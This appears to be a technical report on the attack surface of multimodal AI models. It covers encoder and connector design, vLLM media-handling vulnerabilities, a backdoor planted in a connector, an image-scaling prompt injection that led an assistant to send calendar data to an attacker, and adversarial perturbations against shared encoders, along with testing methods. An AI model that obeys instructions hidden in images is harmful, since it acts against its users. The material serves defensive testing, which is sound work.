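# How added encoders, connectors and multi-task training enlarge the attack surface of multimodal AI models, and how to test and govern them

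## The parts of a multimodal model and the meaning of "attack surface"

A multimodal model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI model that accepts images, sound or video as well as text. Developers usually start with a large language model, a network that has learned from text to predict the next word, and attach parts that turn the other kinds of input into something it can process. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design as a ready-made encoder for each kind of input, a language model trained separately on text, and a connector that joins the encoders to the language model.

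An encoder is a network that turns an image, a recording or a video into lists of numbers, called features. A connector, also called a projector or an adapter, is a network, usually small, that converts those features into the form the language model accepts. The multimodal stack is the whole chain from received file to answer. It includes the software that opens the file, the encoder, the connector, the language model and any filters around the model.

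The parts often come from different suppliers. For PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, two open research systems, the connector is a separate file, and users download the encoder and the language model from their original publishers. An outsider can therefore interfere by sending a doctored picture or by publishing a doctored part. Security engineers use "attack surface" to mean all the places where an outsider can interfere. The term needs a careful definition because people also use it loosely to mean danger.

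### From upload to answer

Suppose an employee photographs a supplier's invoice and asks an office assistant for the total. The photograph arrives as a compressed file, such as a JPEG. Ordinary software unpacks it into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue, and then resizes the grid to suit the encoder. Resizing discards information. The experiments in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) resize every frame to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves ten-point type on an A4 page less than three pixels high. Other designs can keep more detail. Google's Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download the weights), keeps the picture's proportions and offers five limits on the number of tokens per picture, from 70 to 1,120 (Gemma Team, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Tokens are the units that a language model processes.

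The encoder works on the resized grid. Most image encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small squares called patches and compute a list of numbers for each one, taking the other patches into account. Gemma 4's image encoders use patches 16 pixels wide. The connector then converts each list to the length that the language model uses for word pieces. The language model processes the converted lists as it processes word pieces, in one sequence with the employee's question.

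Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the chain as a formula:

y = L(C(E(x)), q)

The formula runs from the inside out. The encoder E turns the input x, here the resized pixel grid, into features. The connector C converts those features, and the language model L combines the result with q, the written question or instruction, to produce the answer y. A stack with several kinds of input has an encoder for each, and Wang and colleagues mark each encoder with a superscript for its kind of input.

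For testing, it matters that the formula starts at x, after software has decoded and resized the uploaded file. If f is that file and D is the software, then x = D(f) and the fuller chain is y = L(C(E(D(f))), q). Filters would add further functions before or after. It also matters that q enters L directly while x first passes through E and C, because a filter that checks only q never inspects the words on a photographed page.

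### Three kinds of connector

The simplest connector is a multilayer perceptron, a few plain network layers that convert each patch separately, so it outputs as many vectors as it receives. LLaVA, an open vision-language model that many later projects copied, uses one. In LLaVA-1.5, it maps each patch's 1,024 numbers to 4,096. Its two weight matrices (1,024 by 4,096 and 4,096 by 4,096) have about 21 million parameters, far below 1% of the language model's size.

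A query-based connector compresses what the language model receives from an image. It has a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, which each gather information from across the image, and only their results go on to the language model. The standard example is the Q-Former in BLIP-2, a vision-language model from Salesforce. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the queries miss an important visual detail, the language model has no other way to get it.

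DeepMind's Flamingo instead adds new cross-attention layers to the language model, which draw on image features as the model generates its answer. A resampler first reduces the image to a fixed number of visual tokens. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) reports that these tokens let a frozen language model work with mixed sequences of images and text. Such a connector is built into the language model rather than shipped as a separate file, which changes who could tamper with it.

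### What training changes and what stays frozen

A part is frozen if training leaves its weights fixed and trainable if training updates them. Developers train a multimodal model in stages and often freeze different parts in each.

| Recipe | Stage | Encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Alignment, about 0.6 million examples | frozen | trainable | frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Visual instruction tuning, about 0.7 million examples | frozen | trainable | trainable |
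| Qwen2.5-VL | Matching images to captions | trainable | not yet involved | not yet involved |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Answering questions about images | trainable | trainable | trainable |
| GLM-5.2 with added vision | Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | frozen | trainable | frozen |

Visual instruction tuning is the stage where a language model learns to follow instructions about images. Multi-task training, which often overlaps with it, trains one model on many kinds of tasks and inputs together, such as captioning, reading text in pictures and answering questions. The Qwen rows follow the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which also mentions a later stage for long videos.

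The last row comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), which connected the image encoder of one model, Kimi K2.6, to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. It froze both and trained only a 50-million-parameter connector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8%, against 42.3% without the images. So a very small connector can carry a lot of useful information.

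It can also change behaviour unintentionally. The supervised examples had empty reasoning sections, and after training on them the system largely stopped writing out its reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems, each converted into an image, restored this behaviour. The language model's weights did not change during either stage, so an auditor who confirms that the language model file is identical to the published one cannot conclude from this that the assembled system behaves like the published model.

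Whether to freeze the encoder is an open engineering question. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as mixed, but in its own experiment, further training of the Gemma 4 image encoder greatly improved results on multimodal tasks. When a developer uses a frozen public encoder, earlier tests of it still apply, but attackers can also download and study the same encoder. After further training, those tests and anything attackers learned from the public version apply only partly. Training on many tasks at once may also change other behaviour.

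### Assembled stacks and models trained on everything from the start

Some developers use native multimodal pre-training instead of joining parts that are already trained. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines this as training a single model from scratch on sequences that mix images and text, so that both share the model's capacity from the start.

That is a different decision from doing without an encoder, though descriptions of models often blur the two. *Beyond Language Modeling* trains on text and images jointly but still uses a frozen encoder. The Gemma Team calls Gemma 4 "natively multimodal", yet most sizes have frozen encoders. The two small models have a 150-million-parameter encoder for images and a 305-million-parameter one for audio, while the 26B and 31B versions have a 550-million-parameter image encoder. Only the 12B model has no encoder. It takes image patches of 48 by 48 pixels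 and 40-millisecond slices of raw audio and feeds them directly into the language model through light projections (about 35 million parameters for images).

Open models in 2026 still usually have the assembled design. Lee and colleagues observe that most current vision-language models update an encoder and a language model together. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, has an image encoder of about 400 million parameters. Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling are the large encoder-free exceptions that also handle audio. GLM-5.2 has no vision unless someone adds it, though in June 2026 it ranked above Kimi K2.6 on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare models' answers blind.

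Harwath and colleagues tested whether encoder-free models make the division into parts obsolete, using Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small. They varied the text and picture accompanying each of 1,000 speech recordings and measured how much the model's internal representation of the speech changed. In Gemma, it hardly changed through the first 12 of 48 layers (similarity stayed well above 0.9) and then drifted. On OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a sound, processing each input separately through the early layers gave the same accuracy as processing them together from the first layer.

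So the early layers act as an encoder, though no file boundary marks where encoding ends. In Inkling-Small, the similarity stayed high almost to the last layer, which makes the boundary harder to locate by this measure. A component-level test, which tests one part alone or with the others held fixed, is still possible in principle, but it requires access to internal layers. In an assembled stack, the tester can run the encoder by itself. An end-to-end test, from input to answer, works the same way in both designs.

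### Attack surface, vulnerability and failure path

Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea of an attack surface informally, for Windows. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing then turned it into a way to compare versions of one system. Counting known bugs misses the bugs nobody has found, so they counted features attackers tend to use, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. They sorted these features along three dimensions: the processes and data an attacker could target or use, the channels used to reach them, and the access rights in force. By this measure, a default installation of Windows Server 2003 was far less exposed than earlier versions. Because the measure is relative, it can rank two similar systems in the same environment but cannot certify either as secure.

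*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) formally defines a system's attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of entry and exit points (the routines through which data comes in or goes out), C is the set of channels, and I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files that both the system and an attacker can read or write. An entry point is direct if it receives data from outside the system and indirect if it receives that data through another part of the system. In the paper's example, a web server's public interface takes a login and passes it to an authentication module.

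The definition fits a multimodal stack well. The image decoder is a direct entry point for a picture, and the encoder, connector and language model are indirect ones. The code that loads a downloaded weights file is also a direct entry point, and a file that an outsider could have altered is an untrusted data item. The definition therefore covers both tampering with parts and malicious uploads, which suits a product assembled from other people's components. From here on, "attack surface" means all the points at which an outsider can put something into a system or change one of its parts. The term is worth defining explicitly because 71% of the papers reviewed in *Attack Surface Definitions*, by Theisen, Munaiah and Williams, neither cited nor stated a definition.

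Manadhata and Wing define system A as having a larger attack surface than system B if A's three sets contain everything in B's and at least one more item. They prove that, with everything else equal, the potential attacks on B are then a proper subset of those on A. This result follows almost directly from their definitions. They count any sequence of steps that includes an input to the system or an output from it as a potential attack, so an employee's ordinary upload qualifies. The theorem compares opportunities for attack and doesn't show how many would succeed. Manadhata and Wing state that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities.

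The ordering is also partial. If a developer replaces one encoder with another, each version has something the other lacks, so neither surface is larger in this sense. The same is true when an encoder-free model replaces an assembled stack, because some separately supplied files disappear but images still enter, now through different weights. More entry points do mean more testing work, however. MITRE's *CQE-9226*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality problems, notes that a product with many inputs and outputs may need a large number of tests.

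A vulnerability is an error or weakness in design, implementation or operation. For Howard and colleagues, anything a system can do but should not be able to do points to a vulnerability. In their example, a program should reject any text longer than 512 characters, but the programmer forgets to check the length, and the program runs code hidden in the excess. The image decoder in a multimodal system can be judged this way because the file format has a specification. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for an encoder, since it would have to give the correct features for every possible photograph. A claim that an encoder is vulnerable therefore depends on a chosen test and a chosen standard of failure, and a reader should ask to see both.

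A failure path is a route from one entry point, through particular parts, to a harmful or wrong output. The photographed invoice can start several such paths. Even without an attacker, the resizer may blur the last digits of the total, and the language model may then supply a plausible figure. Li and colleagues describe how models fall back on what they learned in training when visual detail is missing. Alternatively, the sender may have printed a sentence on the invoice that instructs the assistant to report a different total. In that case the decoder, encoder and connector may all work correctly, and the failure occurs when the language model follows the instruction. Both paths have the same entry point, but a higher resolution would help only with the blurred digits and might make the printed sentence easier for the model to read.

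Several recent surveys state that added kinds of input expand the attack surface, and by the definition above they are right. Whether systems fail more often as a result has to be measured. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. These counts show where researchers have looked and don't establish which input is weakest.

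### The vocabulary of attacks

Many tests look for a small change to an input that causes a large change in the answer. The perturbation budget is the largest change the tester allows. The attacker adds δ to the input x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget and the bars are a measure of size. With the most common measure, a budget of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Other measures limit how many pixels may change but let each one change a lot. A model that withstands every change tried within 8/255 may still fail when a bright sticker is placed in the corner of the image.

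Access describes what the attacker or tester knows. The company that built the assistant and holds all its weights has white-box access. A researcher who knows only which public encoder the product uses has grey-box access. A customer who can only upload files and read the answers has black-box access. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues cover, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix levels.

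A single label such as "white-box" or "black-box" can mislead when a model has several parts. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who has complete copies of the public encoder and language model, wrote the connector himself, and reaches the deployed product only through its normal interface. It is better to state the attacker's access to each part separately. This also helps readers interpret a good result, since a black-box test that finds nothing may only show that the tester had too little access to find a flaw.

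Transfer means that an input crafted against one model also works against another. For instance, a picture that an attacker tunes on a downloaded encoder may mislead a commercial assistant whose developer started from that encoder and trained it further. Hiding a product's weights therefore gives less protection when parts of it are public.

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a part's weights that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Wang and colleagues planted one in a connector. It never showed on clean inputs, but the trigger made the system give the output they had chosen. Their highest attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wants, was 99.9%. This figure assumes that the victim has already installed the poisoned connector, and it doesn't measure how often that happens outside the laboratory.

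### A running example: the office assistant

In this example, a company gives its staff a text-only assistant for questions about documents and email. A year later, the developer adds images so that staff can upload receipts and screenshots, and then adds speech. The table lists what the assistant has at the start and what each addition brings.

| Version | Parts | Where inputs enter | Where someone could alter a part |
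|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Tokenizer (splits text into word pieces), language model, text filter | Typed questions; text of the emails and documents it opens | Language model weights; text training data |
| Images added | Image decoder and resizer, image encoder, image connector | Uploaded photographs and screenshots; pictures inside emails and documents | Decoding library; encoder and connector weights; image training data |
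| Speech added | Audio decoder and resampler, speech encoder, speech connector | Microphone; voice messages and recordings attached to emails | Audio library; encoder and connector weights; speech training data |

The number of parts grows from three to six to nine and the number of input routes from two to four to six, while the number of possible input combinations grows faster. The outputs are still answers on the screen and draft replies. The smallest Gemma 4 models have an image encoder of 150 million parameters and a speech encoder of 305 million, so the encoder added later can be the larger one.

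Half of the input routes in the table do not require the employee to send anything. A stranger who emails the company can get text to the first version, a picture to the second and a recording to the third. The text filter was built only for text. Unless the developer converts pictures and recordings to text and checks the result, a request that the filter would stop if typed can reach the language model unchecked as a photograph or voice message.

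By Manadhata and Wing's definition, each version has a larger attack surface than the one before, as long as the developer only adds parts and leaves the old ones unchanged. Developers often change the old parts too. If they retrain the language model on image tasks, even an employee who never uploads a picture is using a different model from the one the company tested before the upgrade.

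## Testing the software that receives images, audio and video

A developer who adds an image encoder to the office assistant also adds ordinary software, starting with the decoding and resizing step D in the chain y = L(C(E(D(f))), q). Each file format needs its own decoder. A speech encoder needs audio decoders and code that changes the sampling rate and merges channels. Many products also need a downloader, because users can send a link instead of the picture itself. The serving framework, the program that accepts requests and runs the model on them, calls all this code and often keeps a cache so that it doesn't process the same picture twice.

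Any of this code can fail before the model computes anything. A malformed file may crash the server or, in the worst case, let an attacker run commands on it. Training the language model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, and a safety test that sends only well-formed pictures will not find it. The software can also run without error but give the model a different picture from the one the user saw. vLLM, an open-source serving framework, has a detailed public record of such failures.

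### CVE-2026-22778: from a video link to control of the server

CVE-2026-22778, a vulnerability publicly disclosed on 2 February 2026, let a stranger take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which carries the project's advisory, lists all versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as affected. The vulnerability scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

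The attack combined two faults, the first of which was in vLLM's error messages. vLLM opens pictures with PIL, a Python imaging library. When PIL can't recognise a file, it raises an error containing the memory address of the object that holds the file's data, and vLLM returned that text to the sender. Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8.

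The second fault was in a video decoder. vLLM read videos through OpenCV, a computer-vision library that used FFmpeg, a collection of audio and video decoders. FFmpeg's decoder for the JPEG 2000 format could write past the end of the memory reserved for it, and an attacker who controls such a write can sometimes make the program run commands. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) records this flaw in FFmpeg versions before 8.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* states that the vLLM vulnerability depends on this flaw.

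The attacker needed very little access. A default vLLM installation had no authentication, and GitLab notes that requiring an API key did not prevent the attack, because one route through the server processed the file before checking the key.

Servers without a video model were not exposed to the full chain. NVD describes the leak as a response to an invalid image, so an image-only server presumably returned addresses too. But it would not normally send anything to the video decoder, so an attacker who learned an address had no overflow to combine it with. The office assistant would probably have been vulnerable to the leak from the day it accepted photographs, and to the full chain only if the developer later switched to a model that accepts video.

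An assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists no known exploitation and marks the attack as one that can be automated. It dates from 3 February, a day after publication, so it does not cover any later exploitation. The flaw affected AI Inference Server and two other Red Hat products. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so the remedy was to upgrade.

Upgrading did not fully stop the leak. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) explains that the repair added a function to strip memory addresses from error messages, but developers applied it at only four places in the code that handles OpenAI-style requests. In late May, five other lines still returned the raw message, including some in the code for Anthropic-style requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) rates this remaining leak at 5.3 and lists versions before 0.23.1rc0 as affected. Stripping the address makes the overflow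 harder to exploit but does not repair the decoder, so a tester still has to check which copy of FFmpeg the server loads.

### Other media flaws in vLLM

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* listed 20 distinct media-handling flaws from 2025 and 2026 as of late October 2026, with two entries about the same video-frame fault counted as one. Some could fit under more than one cause, so the split by cause is approximate.

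| Main cause | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted memory or processing time | 7 | A recording of a few kilobytes expands to several gigabytes |
| Malformed media data or a confused cache | 5 | Two pictures of different shapes get the same cache key |
| Unsafe fetching of links or files | 4 | The server requests an address on the company's internal network |
| Model receives something other than what people see or hear | 2 | The server ignores a photograph's rotation tag |
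| Decoder overflow, and the leak that helps to exploit it | 2 | CVE-2026-22778 and its incomplete repair |

Only one of the 20 involves memory corruption in a decoder. Most of the others are in vLLM's own code around the decoders, so a test plan limited to the decoding libraries would miss them.

In several cases, the server applied a protection on one route but not on another. vLLM limited decoded audio to 600 seconds for transcription requests, but its chat interface called the same decoder with no limit. One way of submitting video enforced a frame limit (32 by default), but another did not. The speech interface had a 25-megabyte upload limit but checked it only after reading the whole file into memory.

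Attackers can also exhaust a server through the settings that accompany a file. In one test on a server running a Qwen vision model, 74 extra bytes of settings raised peak memory sixfold, from 2,271 to 13,629 mebibytes. A limit on upload size cannot stop this, because the file stays small.

A fault in how software fetches links can return when developers add models. In October 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) described how vLLM fetched media from any address a user supplied, including addresses that only machines inside the operator's network can reach, a flaw called server-side request forgery. The developers then restricted which hosts vLLM could fetch from. In January, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) reported that the code that checked a link and the code that fetched it interpreted backslashes differently, so an attacker could write a link that passed the check but led somewhere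 else. This flaw has a severity of 7.1. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) reported that one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, came with its own code for preparing images and audio, which fetched links and opened local files without using the restricted downloader. A tester who has approved the downloader for one model therefore has to check again when the developer installs another.

Newer advisories continue the pattern. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi* lists one about EPS, an old format for printed graphics. An EPS file is a small program, and opening it can start Ghostscript, a separate interpreter with its own flaws. Corgea, a security vendor, scores the EPS flaw at 8.1 in one entry and 9.8 in another. Corgea also lists a case in which one recording of the maximum permitted length exhausts memory because the Phi-4 multimodal model's audio encoder keeps very large intermediate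 tables.

The databases differ in which vulnerabilities they list as well as how they score them, so an auditor should search at least two. Ecosyste.ms omits CVE-2026-22778, while GitLab's list omits a fault in the Idefics3 family of vision models. According to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr*, that fault could let a picture with a side of one pixel crash the whole server. Auditors also shouldn't rank frameworks' security by the number of vulnerabilities listed. vLLM's long list partly reflects how closely people have examined it, and a competing framework with a short list may simply have had fewer reviewers.

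### When the model receives a different picture

Phones often store a photograph sideways, with a tag that specifies how to rotate it for display. vLLM ignored the tag, so an invoice that looked upright on an employee's screen could reach the model on its side. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) describes this fault and two similar ones. vLLM mishandled transparency in some PNG files, which could make faint overlays visible to the model, and it loaded only the first frame of animated images. The three faults have a combined CVSS severity score of 4.8. CVSS rates technical effects on software, so the score doesn't measure what a misread invoice would cost.

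vLLM merged the channels of an audio recording by averaging them equally, while the international standard for this conversion gives them different weights. An attacker could put speech in a channel that ordinary playback makes nearly inaudible, and the model would still receive it. A moderator who listened to the recording might approve it without hearing that speech.

An attacker can do this more deliberately by exploiting resizing. If the software shrinks a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224, each block of 100 pixels becomes one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 99. An attacker who sets the copied pixels therefore controls the whole small picture, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the other 99%. Bilinear and bicubic resizing calculate a weighted average instead. Bicubic resizing uses 16 pixels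 around each target point, but weights them unequally, so a few pixels still have a large influence. Implementations that smooth the picture first spread the weight over more pixels, which makes the attack harder.

Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, applied this to commercial products in August 2025. The security company hid written instructions in pictures that looked harmless at full size, and the instructions became legible only after the product had shrunk the picture. The attack worked on these products:

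- Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

The researchers had black-box access, so they first had to work out each product's resizing method. They sent each product test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examined the distortions.

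In the most serious demonstration, Trail of Bits connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links an assistant to other applications. It used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which approved every action without asking the user. When the user uploaded a picture, the model followed instructions in text that appeared after resizing, and Zapier sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The harm required both the hidden text and the automatic approval. The model would also have followed visible instructions, but the user might have noticed them.

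Google acknowledged the research but said the problem occurred only if a user disabled safeguards that were on by default. This is a fair point about the calendar theft, although the permissive setting was Zapier's default. It doesn't address the fact that Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one, whatever the user had approved.

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the dimensions of uploads and avoid downscaling. Many encoders accept only a fixed size, however, so some resizing is unavoidable. In that case, the company recommends showing users exactly what the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. It advises against looking for the safest resizing method, since attacks exist beyond the three common methods. It considers the strongest defence to be a rule in the surrounding system that text in a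 picture can never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The post demonstrates that the attack works but gives no success rates.

### How to test this software

The tester should first list every decoder the server can load, with its version and supplier. A list of the packages the developer installed is not enough. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) shows that vLLM's copy of FFmpeg, from the 5.1 series, came inside the OpenCV package, so a search for an installed program called FFmpeg would miss it. The July 2026 release notes *pypi vllm 0.25.1* indicate that TorchCodec, which vLLM can also use to read video, needs the operating system's own FFmpeg. One server may therefore have two copies, and updating one does not update the other. The tester should inspect the running server and add both copies to the software inventory.

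The list also shows what the developer can remove. An assistant that reads receipts and screenshots has no obvious need for JPEG 2000 or EPS, and switching off a decoder removes an entry point.

A version number doesn't always show whether a flaw has been repaired, and neither does being fully updated. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), Ubuntu 24.04 has a repaired FFmpeg still numbered 6.1.1, which a simple comparison with MITRE's "before 8.0" would flag as vulnerable. Ubuntu 22.04 remains unrepaired because its maintainers judged the change too intrusive, so a fully updated machine can still have the flaw. A list can reveal only flaws that somebody has already reported. The FFmpeg flaw had been public for almost five months when the vLLM advisory appeared.

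To look for unreported flaws, testers use a fuzzer, a program that sends another program very large numbers of altered or malformed files and records what breaks. They can fuzz each decoder alone, in a special build that stops at any write outside reserved memory, because many such writes cause no visible crash. They should then fuzz the whole server through every route that accepts media. The fuzzer should also send valid but extreme files, such as a picture one pixel high or a small recording that expands enormously, and vary the settings sent with each file. A server passes if it rejects the bad request, returns an error without memory addresses or file paths, stays within its memory limit and still answers the next user.

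Fuzzing cannot prove that a decoder is safe, because no fuzzer tries every possible file. It also looks for crashes and excessive resource use, so it misses errors that cause neither, such as loading a photograph sideways.

Since some flaws will survive, the developer should isolate each decoder in a separate process with no network access, little memory, a time limit and no access to other users' files. To test the isolation, the tester replaces the decoder with a harmless program that tries to contact an internal address, read a planted file and use too much memory. All three attempts should fail while the rest of the service keeps running. Putting the whole server in a container gives weaker protection. GitLab warns that an attacker who controls one vLLM container could scan the internal network and send false reports to the software that manages the cluster. Even under strict isolation,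 a compromised decoder can still pass the model any image the attacker chooses.

Remote links need a separate restriction. Snyk's *vllm@0.5.0.post1 vulnerabilities* recommends a list of permitted domains that is empty by default, so that administrators must approve each domain. The tester should try links that redirect to another address and links with unusual punctuation, and should test every installed model that has its own preparation code. A firewall rule that stops the server from reaching internal addresses also covers code that ignores the list, as MiMo-V2-Omni's did. Neither measure helps if a permitted domain lets strangers upload files, as most file-sharing sites do.

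Until a fix is available, the operator can turn off media input. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), on a crash caused by image data of the wrong shape, suggests limiting access to trusted users with an API key or setting the number of permitted images and recordings to zero. According to the entry, the second option defeats the purpose of a multimodal model.

The developer should log and display the exact input that goes to the encoder, after all rotation, resizing and merging of channels. The tester sends a fixed set of files (a rotated photograph, a partly transparent picture, an animation, a very large image, a recording with several channels) through the server and compares the logged input with what an ordinary viewer or player produces. This check finds mismatches that fuzzing misses. The logs will contain receipts, faces and voices, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

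A preview of the exact input helps only if someone looks at it. When a picture or recording reaches the office assistant inside an email or document, nobody inspects it before the model processes it, so the developer has to rely on confirmation before the assistant sends anything or acts. A preview also cannot help against a picture that looks normal to a person at every size but still misleads the encoder.

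## Testing the encoder

An attacker can change the encoder's output by adding a faint pattern to the pixels that most people would miss or take for camera noise. An invoice altered this way still looks right, but the encoder produces features that fit a different image. An encoder test measures how far such a pattern can shift the features and how much that shift affects the model's answer.

### Why a faint pattern can have a large effect

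A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose these run from 0 to 1 and one feature is a weighted sum of them all, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker limited to 4/255 can change each number by about 0.016. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the others, every change pushes the feature in the same direction, moving it by about 24 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the feature by only 0.06.

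Over very small changes, a real encoder behaves roughly like a weighted sum, and anyone who has its weights can calculate which way to push each pixel. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly calculates these directions and takes a small step along them, cutting back any change that exceeds the budget. Random noise does not follow these directions, so testing with it reveals almost nothing about how the encoder handles attacks.

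Ordinary training gives an encoder little protection against pictures tuned to mislead it. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to give each picture features similar to those of its caption. It was trained on 400 million ordinary pictures with captions, which did not include pictures tuned to mislead it.

### One encoder in many products

Many developers start from a published encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo have different language models but the same CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14 (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, *Robust CLIP*, 2024). *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) lists other models that share an encoder. Phi-4 Multimodal, LLaVA-OneVision and MiniCPM-o all started from the same 400-million-parameter version of SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share a third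 encoder, EVA-G.

An attacker who finds a weakness in a shared encoder can try it on every product that contains it. The attack that takes the least effort is a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that misleads the encoder on most pictures. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pattern computed from the encoder alone works across models with the same encoder, even when their language models differ. An attacker who added such a pattern to the background of a digital invoice template could reuse it on every invoice without further computation.

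Kim and colleagues also looked for the weakest points inside the encoder. In each attention layer, every patch collects information from the other patches. Query and key vectors determine how much a patch takes from each of the others, and value vectors hold the content it takes. The researchers aimed each pattern at one kind of vector, in the early, middle or late layers or in all of them.

On LLaVA-1.5, patterns aimed at the value vectors of the middle layers succeeded on 93.6% of classification questions, compared with 21.8% for patterns aimed at the value vectors of all layers together. The gap was smaller for InstructBLIP (93.7% compared with 40.5%) and slight for Qwen2.5-VL (96.0% compared with 88.9%). On InstructBLIP, attacking the middle layers' query and key vectors worked almost as well as attacking their value vectors. So the exact weak point varies by model, and a tester who attacks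 only the encoder's final output may underestimate what an attacker can do.

### How much of the change reaches the language model

A change in the features matters only if the connector passes it on. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, prove a minimum for the simplest case, a connector that multiplies the features by a single matrix W:

‖Δz W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δz‖

Here Δz is the change in the encoder's features, with one row per patch, and the bars measure its overall size (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). The matrix W stretches or shrinks a change by a factor that depends on the change's direction, and the smallest of these factors is its smallest singular value, σ_min(W). The change reaching the language model is therefore at least σ_min(W) times the change at the encoder.

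For example, an encoder might produce two numbers, and a connector might double the first and halve the second, so the connector's smallest singular value is 0.5. Clean features of (3, 1) then reach the language model as (6, 0.5). If an attack moves the features by 2 to (3, 3), the language model receives (6, 1.5), a change of 1, which is the minimum possible (0.5 × 2). If the attack instead moves them by 2 to (5, 1), the language model receives (10, 0.5), a change of 4.

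If the connector multiplies the second number by 0 instead of 0.5, the attack that moved the features to (3, 3) has no effect, because the language model receives (6, 0) before and after. The smallest singular value is then 0, so the inequality only requires the change to be at least zero, which is always true. Any matrix that outputs fewer numbers than it receives has at least one direction in which the input can change without changing the output. A query-based connector, which compresses a whole picture into a few vectors, will usually have many such directions.

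The result also doesn't show that the answer changes. Suppose the language model answers "yes" whenever the first number it receives exceeds 5. The attack to (3, 3) moves the features by 2 but leaves that number at 6, so the answer stays "yes". An attack to (2.4, 1) moves the features by only 0.6 but lowers the number to 4.8, which flips the answer. A tester therefore can't rank attacks by how far they move the features.

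Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The proof covers only one matrix, but that model's connector has two with a nonlinear step between them, so the figure does not guarantee a minimum for the whole connector. Experiments are therefore needed to justify attacking the encoder alone.

### Attacking the encoder alone

VEAttack assumes grey-box access, in which the attacker has the encoder but not the connector, language model or question. It searches for a change to the picture that makes its patch features point in as different a direction as possible from those of the clean picture. Mei and colleagues ran it for 100 steps on CLIP ViT-L/14 and gave the altered pictures to OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The table shows averages over the three models.

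| Task | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Fall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO pictures | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captions, Flickr30k pictures | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions about pictures (VQAv2) | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |

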